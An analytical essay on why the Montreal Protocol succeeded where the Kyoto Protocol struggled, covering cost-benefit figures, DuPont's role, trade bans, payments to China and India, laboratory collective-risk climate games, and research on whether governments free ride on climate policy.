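In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the American legal scholar Sunstein attributes the reversal to what each treaty offered the United States. His ozone figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and his climate figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

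| US benefits and costs, billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

*Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars, Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.*

Each dollar the United States spent on the Montreal Protocol would have returned about $170 in benefits if all members complied, and $65 if it cut CFCs unilaterally, compared with about 4 cents for a dollar spent on Kyoto. Most of the Montreal benefit came from preventing deaths. The EPA forecast more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Discounting the future heavily would greatly reduce the value placed on preventing such distant deaths, but the benefit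 would have to fall by over 98% before unilateral cuts cost more than they returned.

The United States was not in a prisoners' dilemma over ozone, because it would have gained even if it alone had cut ozone-depleting chemicals. It still had good reason to want a treaty, since acting alone would mostly have delayed the loss. Without controls, forecasters expected half the ozone layer to be gone by 2100. If only the United States acted, the loss would still reach 49%, compared with 1.2% under the agreement.

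Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would lower warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, which makes its benefits look tiny. Worldwide trading in emission permits would have cut the American cost from $325 billion to $91 billion, still more than seven times the benefit.

### Did governments act on these figures?

The EPA published its analysis in 1988, after governments had signed the protocol. But the White House's Council of Economic Advisers had already found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, which settled a dispute inside the Reagan administration. The Kyoto figures come from a book published in 2000, so they cannot have influenced the Senate's 95–0 vote in 1997.

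Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, doubts that such calculations mattered much. He worked in the American government from 1992 to 2001 and recalls agencies with different duties and values bargaining over climate policy without an estimate they all accepted. He blames politics instead: a Congress hostile to regulation, a Senate that had almost stopped approving environmental treaties, and a president, George W. Bush, with ties to the oil industry. When one of his staff asked why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush reportedly said, "It wouldn't be cool."

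Magraw is probably right that few politicians consulted the numbers. But hostility to regulation is a weak explanation, because Ronald Reagan's administration was also hostile to it and still pushed for deep cuts in CFCs. Sunstein's argument still holds if officials had only a rough sense that the ozone treaty was a bargain and the climate treaty was expensive.

In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan of the Congressional Budget Office question the estimated benefits of limiting climate change. In the estimates Sunstein used, warming of 2.5°C costs India 4.9% of its output, the United States 0.45% and China 0.22%, which gives the two largest emitters little reason to act. But these averages represent a small chance of catastrophe as a modest, certain loss. Nordhaus and Boyer themselves put the loss from catastrophic climate change at about 22% of output for both the United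 States and China. A government that wanted insurance against such a loss might pay far more than the averages suggest, and it would have less reason to fear that its rival would fare better in the disaster.

### DuPont and its European rivals

CFC makers at first fought regulation much as oil companies later did. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest producer, told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative", and the industry paid for a publicity campaign to discredit the link.

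In 1986 DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs. That October, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), it announced that substitutes for the main CFCs could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. The substitutes cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs stayed legal everywhere. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty, because production might otherwise move to countries outside it. American industry used the same fear of relocation to argue against the Kyoto Protocol.

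DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA panel blamed CFCs for the ozone hole over Antarctica and reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

European producers had more to lose. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Europe did not follow, and it then overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty so they could sell them.

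The suspicion was reasonable, though Sunstein finds DuPont's motives unclear. He thinks concern for its public image and the hope of beating foreign competitors both played a part. CFCs were also not especially profitable. The Europeans may have resented an American gain or feared losing sales. By 1990 ICI had realised it could sell substitutes too, and the European Community was asking for a total phase-out by 2000.

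### How the trade ban worked

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have kept using cheap CFCs while others paid to protect the ozone layer. To prevent this, the treaty banned members from trading CFCs, and later products containing them, with countries outside it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considers this ban the main incentive to join.

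Suppose a country saves 4 units by staying out of the treaty but loses 1 unit in trade for every country that has joined. When the treaty has two members, the country still gains 2 units by staying out, so it does. When there are six, it would lose 2 units, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for everyone else. Under an ordinary climate treaty, by contrast, free riding becomes more attractive as others join.

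South Korea's decision to join seems to fit this account. It was rapidly expanding its CFC production and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty's ban could be extended to goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992. The OECD notes that it also had other reasons to join, including access to financial help and new technology.

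The threat to restrict trade was credible because carrying it out helped the members. A member that refused CFCs and refrigerators from non-members protected its own manufacturers from cheaper competitors. Barrett writes that the restrictions never had to be imposed. The import ban did take legal effect in January 1990, but most countries with much trade to lose joined, so members seldom needed to use it.

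Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But before agreeing to join the next period, it could demand a limit generous enough to cancel the penalty. The penalty was also not legally binding.

Copying the trade ban for carbon dioxide would be difficult because a steel beam does not contain the carbon dioxide released in making it, whereas a refrigerator contains its CFCs. The ozone negotiators had a similar problem with electronics cleaned with CFCs, which often left no detectable trace, and in 1993 they abandoned a proposed ban on such goods. Under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, the EU now tries to calculate the emissions from making a few products.

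### Paying China and India to join

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but China and India had almost 40% of the world's people, and most of them did not yet own a refrigerator. The protocol gave developing countries with low CFC use ten extra years to comply. Few joined, and China and India said they would join only if they received enough money.

In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of replacing CFCs. Its initial budget for 1991 to 1993 was $160 million, with another $80 million to cover China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

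In theory, a state that fears a disaster more than its rival does can pay the rival to sign a treaty, and rich countries did this for the ozone treaty. They had more to gain, partly because ozone loss mainly raises the risk of skin cancer for light-skinned people. The cost was also low, at $2.27 billion in total contributions by July 2007, whereas they later accepted a goal of $100 billion a year for climate finance. But the United States at first opposed the fund, partly because it might set a precedent for climate change. Orszag and Dinan see a similar difficulty in paying China to cut greenhouse gases, because the more attractive a deal is for China, the worse it is for the United States.

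The extra ten years allowed China's consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, to nearly double between 1986 and 1994, while American consumption fell to about zero. The Senate later refused to accept this pattern at Kyoto, yet it had approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988.

A treaty could exempt a competitor and still be acceptable. The ozone treaty's exemption for developing countries had an end date and let them raise production only for their "basic domestic needs", so it threatened American manufacturers less. The OECD found very few factories that had moved to escape the controls.

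### Acting before the science was settled

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, while researchers were still debating the cause and before a NASA panel blamed CFCs. The theory that CFCs destroy ozone had looked weaker a few years earlier. In 1982 American negotiators said they would not have banned CFC spray cans if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since.

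Governments dealt with the uncertainty by starting with a partial cut and having expert panels review the evidence regularly. They could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without ratifying it again. Rich countries originally promised only to halve the main CFCs by 1998, but they phased them out by the end of 1995.

Magraw objects that climate change was far more uncertain, and he is right. Scientists did not know how much the planet would warm or how particular places would be affected, and economists did not know what clean energy would cost. But an unnecessary Kyoto would also have cost the United States many times as much as an unnecessary ozone treaty. If CFCs had turned out to be harmless, the country would have wasted about $21 billion by the EPA's estimate.

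### Why two treaties are not enough to separate the causes

Ozone depletion was in many ways easier to solve than climate change. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* cites an easily explained danger, reasonable substitutes and benefits that exceeded costs for most countries. The CFC industry was also small. American companies sold about $500 million of CFCs in 1987, roughly 0.01% of the country's output, though the goods and services that used them were worth $28 billion. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. DuPont could also keep using its chemists and selling to its customers when it switched to replacements, while a coal company owns mines that would be worth little if people stopped burning coal.

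The Senate's approval of the Montreal Protocol shows that senators will sometimes accept limits on an American industry while China is exempt. But the ozone and climate treaties differ in cost, industry, trade rules and payments, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's design made a huge difference, but he also calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable". If CFCs had been as hard to replace as coal, countries might have refused to adopt the trade ban.

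### The same design for a greenhouse gas

The 2016 Kigali Amendment is a useful third case because it applied the Montreal Protocol to a climate problem. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone. But as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains, HFCs can warm the planet thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide.

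Under the amendment, the United States and most other rich countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, while China must cut them by 80% by 2045. From 2033, members may not trade HFCs with countries that have not joined. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to a widely cited estimate.

American manufacturers supported the amendment because they expected to gain from it. Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, were already selling replacements. A 2018 study for the industry predicted that joining would create 33,000 manufacturing jobs by 2027 and increase exports, and that American firms would lose part of the world market if the United States stayed out. The National Association of Manufacturers, which had opposed a climate treaty in 1997, lobbied for the amendment.

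The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. Senators also voted 96–0 to have the government seek to remove China from the protocol's list of developing countries, which have later deadlines, but they did not make approval depend on success. They were willing to accept a rival's later deadline when American companies expected to make money from the amendment.

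However, HFCs account for only about 2% of greenhouse gas emissions, and companies already had substitutes. The amendment shows that this design can work for a climate danger, but not that it would work for coal.

### Cheating and the CFC-11 emissions

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably breaking the Montreal Protocol. Annual emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production.

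A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some of the offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

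Companies cheated because using CFC-11 let them undercut competitors that obeyed the law. The treaty's ban on trade with non-members did not deter them because China was a member. Public exposure and Chinese enforcement probably ended most of the cheating. Beijing also had little reason to protect these companies, which were small and could buy substitutes.

Unlike carbon dioxide, CFC-11 has no important natural source, so any rise in emissions must come from human activity. But when emissions did rise, monitoring stations covered too little of the world, so they could locate only part of the increase.

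### Did the danger outweigh competitiveness?

The Montreal Protocol largely removed the conflict between protecting the ozone layer and competing with other countries. DuPont wanted a worldwide market for its substitutes, South Korea wanted to protect its exports, and China and India joined after rich countries agreed to pay. Even the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War, after negotiators let it finish CFC factories it was already building. CFCs mattered little to the military balance, so neither superpower had much to fear from the other's gain.

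The American spray-can ban of 1978 came closer to costly restraint, because it limited American producers while their European competitors kept selling. But the ban cost little, because consumers had already cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half.

Fear of skin cancer was still essential. Without it, governments would have had no reason to ban a cheap and useful chemical, and DuPont would have had few buyers for a more expensive substitute. It was strong enough to justify a modest cost, the threat of trade restrictions and a small fund. Governments have not agreed on a trade threat or a fund large enough to achieve similar cuts in carbon dioxide.

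## Laboratory games about avoiding a shared disaster

Laboratory experiments can isolate causes that are hard to separate in the ozone and climate treaties. Economists and biologists have run many games, played for real money, in which a group must pay to prevent a loss for every member.

### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the design that most later games copy.

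1. Six players receive €40 each.
2. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, then sees what the others paid.
3. If the account holds at least €120 after the last round, the players keep whatever money they have left.
4. If it holds less, they lose everything they have left with a probability they have known from the start: 90%, 50% or 10%. They don't get their payments back.

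A player who pays €2 every round keeps €20, and six such players reach the target exactly. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Cooperation therefore leaves the group better off on average only at the highest risk.

In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, about half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and almost all failed when it was 50% or 10%. Groups facing a 10% risk were better off gambling, so their failures are not evidence of selfishness. The failures at 90% are harder to excuse. Many groups narrowly missed the target, which is the worst possible result, because the players had paid most of the cost and still faced the full risk.

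Hagel, Milinski and Marotzke (2017), in *The level of climate-change mitigation depends on how humans assess the risk*, repeated the 90% game, and seven of 11 groups reached €120. They also tested versions in which the risk fell gradually as the group paid more. In one, the risk stayed at 90% until the account held €80 and then fell steadily to zero at €120, and only one of 11 groups reached the target. In another, the risk fell steadily from the first euro, and no group reached the target.

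But the players in both gradual versions took home about €17 on average, compared with €12 in the original game, because narrowly missing the target now left only a modest risk. Much of the damage from warming also grows gradually. A government that lets the world slightly overshoot 2°C may be accepting some extra risk to save money, as these players did, though other countries will bear much of that risk.

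### Rich and poor players

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested what happens when some players start with an advantage. They put 240 students into groups of six and set the risk of disaster at 50%. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal version, it took €2 a round from each player. In the unequal version, it took €4 a round from three players, leaving them with €28 each, and nothing from the other three, who kept €40 each. The richer players represented countries that had grown rich through past emissions.

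If everyone paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, a poor player would finish with €14. A poor player who paid nothing and took a 50% chance of losing €28 would also finish with €14 on average. The poor would therefore gain nothing from splitting the remaining cost equally, while the rich would finish with €26 instead of an expected €20.

In half of the games, players could also announce twice how much they intended to pay. Nothing bound them to these pledges.

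| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the successful unequal groups, the rich paid more in the later rounds, so that rich and poor each paid about €20 in total. In the failing groups, the rich paid about €13 and the poor €18. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more in the later rounds. Governments were similarly divided over past emissions.

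With only ten groups in each version, the difference between five successes and two could easily be luck. The evidence for pledges is a little stronger, because they helped in both versions. In a later experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results, though it had no effect on determined free riders.

### Not knowing where the disaster starts

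The players in these games knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, whereas governments don't know how much warming would tip an ice sheet. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether this difference matters, using 40 groups of ten students.

Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. The cheap chips represented ordinary emission cuts, and the expensive ones represented removing carbon dioxide from the air. Players also had €20 that they could lose but not spend. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost a further sum. Before buying, each player proposed a group total and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

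In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other versions, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain values after the players had bought their chips. The table gives averages per group, in chips.

| What players did not know | Proposed total | Total pledged | Total bought | Groups that escaped |
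|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought so few chips that they had no chance of avoiding the disaster. The other four still faced a risk of at least 80%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Any group could have eliminated the risk, but none did, as the threshold models predict. If all ten players had bought 20 chips each, they would each have gone home with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

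When players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Each of the two groups that failed had one player who bought far fewer than pledged. When players knew only the range, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. Many of these players said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to encourage the others, and some thought that a proposal below 200 would be more believable.

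Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but this was a mild test. At these prices, buying a fair share was worthwhile for any loss above €5.25, and the smallest possible loss was €10. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who suspect the danger might be trivial, which is the kind of doubt the oil industry encouraged.

### How much uncertainty is too much

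In their later experiment on tipping points, Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15 and varied how precisely players knew the threshold. According to their model, cooperation should collapse once the range of possible thresholds exceeds about 15.8 chips.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to escape | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
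| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Results changed sharply between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. With the 10-chip range, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid disaster still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. The figures for exactly 150 chips and for 100 to 200 chips match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same games. The three rows between them contain the new evidence.

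How much uncertainty about a tipping point players can face and still cooperate depends on the size of the loss. If the loss had been €150 instead of €15, players should have been able to cooperate with an uncertainty range of about 158 chips. Nobody knows the equivalent range for the climate, so it doesn't follow that climate scientists must locate a tipping point to within 10% before governments will act.

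### Warnings that arrive halfway

Scientists may learn more about a tipping point as the world gets closer to it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used the six-player game to test whether an early warning would help. Their 240 participants at an Australian university had $40 each, and a group that fell short of the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and before round six some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

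| What players knew | Average chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed midway to $84–$156 | 38% |
| Narrowed midway to $108–$132 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no useful effect. The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but with ten groups in each version, the increase from 42% to 61% could still be chance. Groups that received the precise warning could have eliminated the risk by paying $22 a player, but only two of the ten did. Most aimed for a group total of about $120, the middle of the range, and accepted a roughly even chance of disaster to save $2 each.

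Uncertainty did less damage here than in the poker-chip games, where nearly every group with a wide range was certain to fail. Playing over ten rounds may have helped, because players could see whether the others were contributing. The range also started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in the poker-chip games did not reduce it.

A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than anyone thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested this online with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens. Some groups at first knew only that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was around 150. They raised their contributions sharply, but only 28% reached 150 after a moderately precise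 warning and 36% after a very precise one. Among groups that had known from the start that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150.

The late warning left little room to recover. A group that had paid 50 tokens by the halfway point could reach 150 only if all five players paid the maximum in every remaining round.

The most important result in this experiment came from groups that received no warning but knew the exact threshold from the start. All groups reached a threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64% reached one of 150. Reaching 100 left each player with 20 tokens on average, and reaching 150 left 10, while a player in a group that contributed nothing would keep 4. Cooperation was still worthwhile at the higher threshold, but the gain fell from 16 tokens to 6. Groups can therefore fail to cooperate even when they know the threshold, if reaching it requires large contributions.

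### Players who leave the cost to others

In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti tested whether damage along the way would increase cooperation, running the six-player game with 540 students in Nottingham. In some groups, everyone lost money in rounds two, four, six and eight if the group was behind schedule. Payments rose before these losses and then dropped again, and the groups that faced them reached the final target no more often than the others.

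About a third of the players paid less than £20, their fair share. Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) puts the proportion at around 40% across this and other studies. More than half of the remaining players in the groups facing losses paid extra to cover the gap, and those who paid least took home the most. The extra payments usually fell short when four or five of the six players paid too little. In one group, however, two players covered the shortfall left by the other four by paying £40 and £28. The player who paid £40 kept none of the original money.

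The researchers call everyone who paid less than £20 an "extortioner". The word is too strong for what looks like ordinary free riding. Players couldn't communicate, let alone threaten each other, and the label covers even someone who paid £18.

Governments negotiate on behalf of other people, and *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) added elected representatives to the game. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015), an earlier summary of what appears to be the same experiment, describes six "countries" of three players each. After each game, players could re-elect their representative or vote them out. They tended to choose people who paid little. Other representatives made up most of the difference, so everyone gained, but the low payers and the people they represented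 gained most. If voters behave like this, elections may favour leaders who leave the cost to other countries, even when the voters want to avoid the disaster.

### From students to governments

These experiments provide good evidence that what players know about the threshold affects whether they avoid the disaster. When Barrett and Dannenberg changed only that knowledge, the share of groups that avoided the disaster fell from eight in ten to none. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and games with other rules have found the same effect, though usually a weaker one.

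It is much less certain that the result applies to governments. Most of the players were students with perhaps €20 or €30 at stake, and the disaster came within the hour, whereas climate damage will fall largely on people who are not yet old enough to vote. But the games are harder than the real problem in one respect, because they usually require players to give up half of their money, a much larger share than most estimates of the cost of limiting warming.

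Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in 2012 that, if their results were a reliable guide, countries might emit more in 2020 than they had pledged after Copenhagen. China, the European Union and the United States all met their main pledges, although the United States did so only because the pandemic reduced its emissions. Governments had mostly promised what they expected to do anyway, whereas the students had promised too much. Anonymous players also lose nothing by breaking their word, but a government has to face its voters and negotiate with the same countries again.

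The largest gap is that none of the experiments described here rewarded players for finishing ahead of the others. A player who finishes with €30 when another has €10 can't use the difference to threaten or outbid anyone. The experiments test whether people will pay to avoid a shared danger, but they don't test whether people will do so when paying makes a rival stronger.

Grieco's formula for relative gains suggests that rivalry would do most damage when one player has to make up for another's shortfall. Suppose that four players in the 90% game have paid €20 each and a fifth, B, has paid only €12. The sixth player, A, must pay €28 to reach the target, which leaves A with €12 and B with €28. If A pays only €20, the group falls short, and A can expect to keep €2 and B €2.80. A player who cares only about its own money pays the €28, because €12 is better than €2. But if A gives the gap between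 itself and B as much weight as its own payoff (*k* = 1), paying €28 is worth 12 − 16 = −4 to A and paying €20 is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so A lets the group fail.

If B had paid €20 too, A would have paid the last €20 even with *k* = 1, because paying would be worth 20 to A and paying nothing only 6. Rivalry this strong would therefore stop one player from paying the other's share, but it would not stop the two from splitting the cost equally. The United States and China, however, have never agreed on what an equal split would be.

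## Whether publics and governments waited for other countries to act

Governments can see what other governments do about the climate, just as players in the laboratory games can see each other's payments. If free riding or fear of rivals blocked climate policy, governments should have acted when others did and not otherwise. Many did not follow that pattern. Finland, Norway and Sweden were taxing carbon by 1991, before the climate convention existed, and Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol after the United States had rejected it.

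### Did governments copy each other?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reasoned that if the free-riding account were right, governments would match each other's policies and do little until a treaty dealt with free riding. They reviewed policy data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found weak evidence for both predictions. In their reading, governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, with or without such a treaty.

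Australia's climate policy changed with its elections, not with the behaviour of the two largest emitters, China and the United States. Australia put a price on industrial carbon emissions in July 2012, and a new government repealed it in July 2014. Four months later the United States and China announced their emissions targets together in Beijing, but Australia did not bring the price back.

Two promises made around the time of the Copenhagen conference fit the argument less well. The European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020 whatever others did, and offered 30% if other countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the higher target, although its emissions fell by more than 30%, partly because of the pandemic. Canada set the same target as the United States and said it would adjust its own to match whatever Congress passed. Both cases suggest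 other countries' policies affected how much a government promised, even if they didn't determine whether it acted. Canada, though, was worried about the United States, which was its ally and largest customer rather than a rival.

In 1993 Sweden lowered the carbon tax on manufacturers to a quarter of the general rate, largely to protect them from foreign competitors. Households still paid the full rate.

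Another test is whether more populous countries charge more for carbon, since each country suffers a share of the damage from its own emissions roughly proportional to its population. If a tonne does $100 of damage worldwide, a government that counts only the harm to its own people should charge about $20 in a country with a fifth of the world's population and about 10 cents in one with a thousandth. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) found no such pattern in carbon prices from 2020. Sweden, with little more than a thousandth of the world's people, was charging over $100. This is strong evidence that free riding doesn't explain why some countries charge more than others, but almost all of them may still charge too little because they ignore the harm to foreigners.

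Houser, Larsen and Greenstone asked whether the rest of the world free rides on American pledges. They divided the cuts other countries had pledged by those the United States had pledged, and got ratios from 2.5 to 10.8. They suggest that American policy can unlock pledges elsewhere, but the ratio can't show that it did. The United States produces about 13% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, so the ratio would be nearly 7 even if every country independently promised the same percentage cut.

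### Conflict within countries

Aklin and Mildenberger argue instead that climate policy depends on a conflict between winners and losers inside each country. A carbon price hurts coal miners and helps companies that build wind farms, and the government's choice depends on which side has more power. This would explain why American and Australian policy changed so often when a different party took office.

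*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes the two sides by what they own. One side owns assets that warm the climate, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms, and the other owns assets that warming endangers, such as coastal homes and fisheries. The theory counts labour as an asset, so a coal miner belongs to the first group.

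The balance of power between the groups can change, because political influence depends partly on wealth. A limit on emissions makes coal plants less valuable, so their owners have less money for lobbying and the next limit is easier to pass. If the owners block the first limit, they keep their money, and further warming reduces the value of coastal property. Colgan and colleagues expect the conflict to become more bitter as each side risks losing everything.

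People who can't easily exchange their assets have the most reason to fight climate policy. An investment fund can sell its coal shares quickly, but a miner may find only lower-paid work in the solar industry. Compensation could weaken this opposition, and Colgan and colleagues complain that climate campaigners were slow to consider it.

Saudi Arabia is the best evidence offered by critics of the free-riding account. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but Saudi Arabia doesn't want any country to cut because its income depends on others burning oil. It tried to undermine the UN's scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C.

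So far, the theory explains obstruction better than action, because there is much less evidence that the owners of endangered assets influence policy. An article on the academic website E-International Relations points out that the Netherlands, a low-lying country with much to lose from rising seas, has been rather lukewarm on climate change. The Maldives has campaigned effectively at UN talks but has had little effect on the large emitters.

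### What the free-riding model really predicts

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, argue that Aklin and Mildenberger tested the wrong predictions. In their view, standard models of collective action imply neither that governments match each other's policies nor that they do nothing without a treaty. If so, evidence against those two predictions would not show whether governments free ride.

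Suppose a country can make ten emissions cuts, which cost it 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each cut is worth 3.5 to the country and 35 to the world as a whole, so all ten are worth making for the world. A selfish government makes only the three cheapest, and it does so without a treaty and whatever other countries do. An observer might conclude from this unconditional action that the government wasn't free riding, when it was free riding on the other seven cuts.

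In a different version of the theory, governments interact repeatedly and match each other's emissions cuts, threatening to stop if others stop. Many political scientists and diplomats have hoped that climate cooperation would work this way. Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence counts against that hope, even if it doesn't contradict the simpler model.

They stood by their conclusion in a reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). The criticism in the title is fair, since a theory this influential ought to have better evidence. But they concede in their own paper that the two theories predict many of the same facts. For example, if a government drops a carbon tax after steelworkers complain that foreign mills don't pay one, the decision counts as evidence for either theory.

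The reasons governments give can help distinguish between the theories. In *Exploring the problem structure of policy making*, Aldal studied UN conference speeches and domestic press releases from the five countries that raised their Paris targets in 2022: Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. The governments referred to both collective action and domestic conflict, but they spoke more about collective action to foreign audiences than at home. The two democracies, Australia and Norway, referred to domestic conflict more often than the other three.

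Ministers choose their words to suit their listeners, so the difference between audiences is little evidence of their motives. All five countries had also decided to do more, so they are a poor guide to what stops a government from acting. The timing of Australia's decision may be more informative, since the country raised its target within weeks of a change of government in May 2022.

### What voters say

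Most people tell pollsters that their country should act whatever other countries do. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) drew on surveys from 26 countries. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, 79% of respondents wanted their side to do as much as it could even if others did less, while 21% wanted it to do only as much as others. In a second survey, of 16 mostly developing countries, 86% favoured action with or without a global agreement. The figure was 96% in China and 73% in the United States.

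Respondents did not have to pay anything to give these answers. The second survey asked only whether their country would have "a responsibility to take steps", so agreeing did not commit them to a particular tax. Tingley and Tomz found that people who expected energy prices to rise were at least as willing to act as others, but expecting a higher price is different from paying it. In Washington State, where concern about the climate is widespread, voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018.

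Tingley and Tomz also ran an experiment with 708 Americans. They asked what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels, and scored the answers from −100 (use far more) to 100 (use far less). The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. The score did not fall when other countries increased their use. A small minority wanted to retaliate by burning more, but about as many wanted to make up for the damage by burning less. The sample contained twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern was similar in both parties.

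Many of the same people were willing to punish a polluter in other ways. The experiment described a trading partner that had promised to burn less fossil fuel but was burning much more. Half of the respondents read that the country had broken a treaty, and the rest read that it had only said it would cut its fossil fuel use.

| What the United States should do | After a spoken promise | After a treaty |
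|---|---|---|
| Burn more fossil fuel itself | 3% | 2% |
| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |
| Nothing | 19% | 11% |

These results are a problem for the repeated-game models, which depend on a threat that hardly any respondents wanted to carry out. They give more support to trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty, though respondents did not have to consider what losing the trade would cost them.

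Other experiments have found that voters do care what other countries do. Bechtel and Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to judge hypothetical climate treaties in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*. Treaties with more members were more popular. A package of features that made a treaty look fairer and more effective raised American support from 29% to 47%, but that increase doesn't show the effect of wider membership alone.

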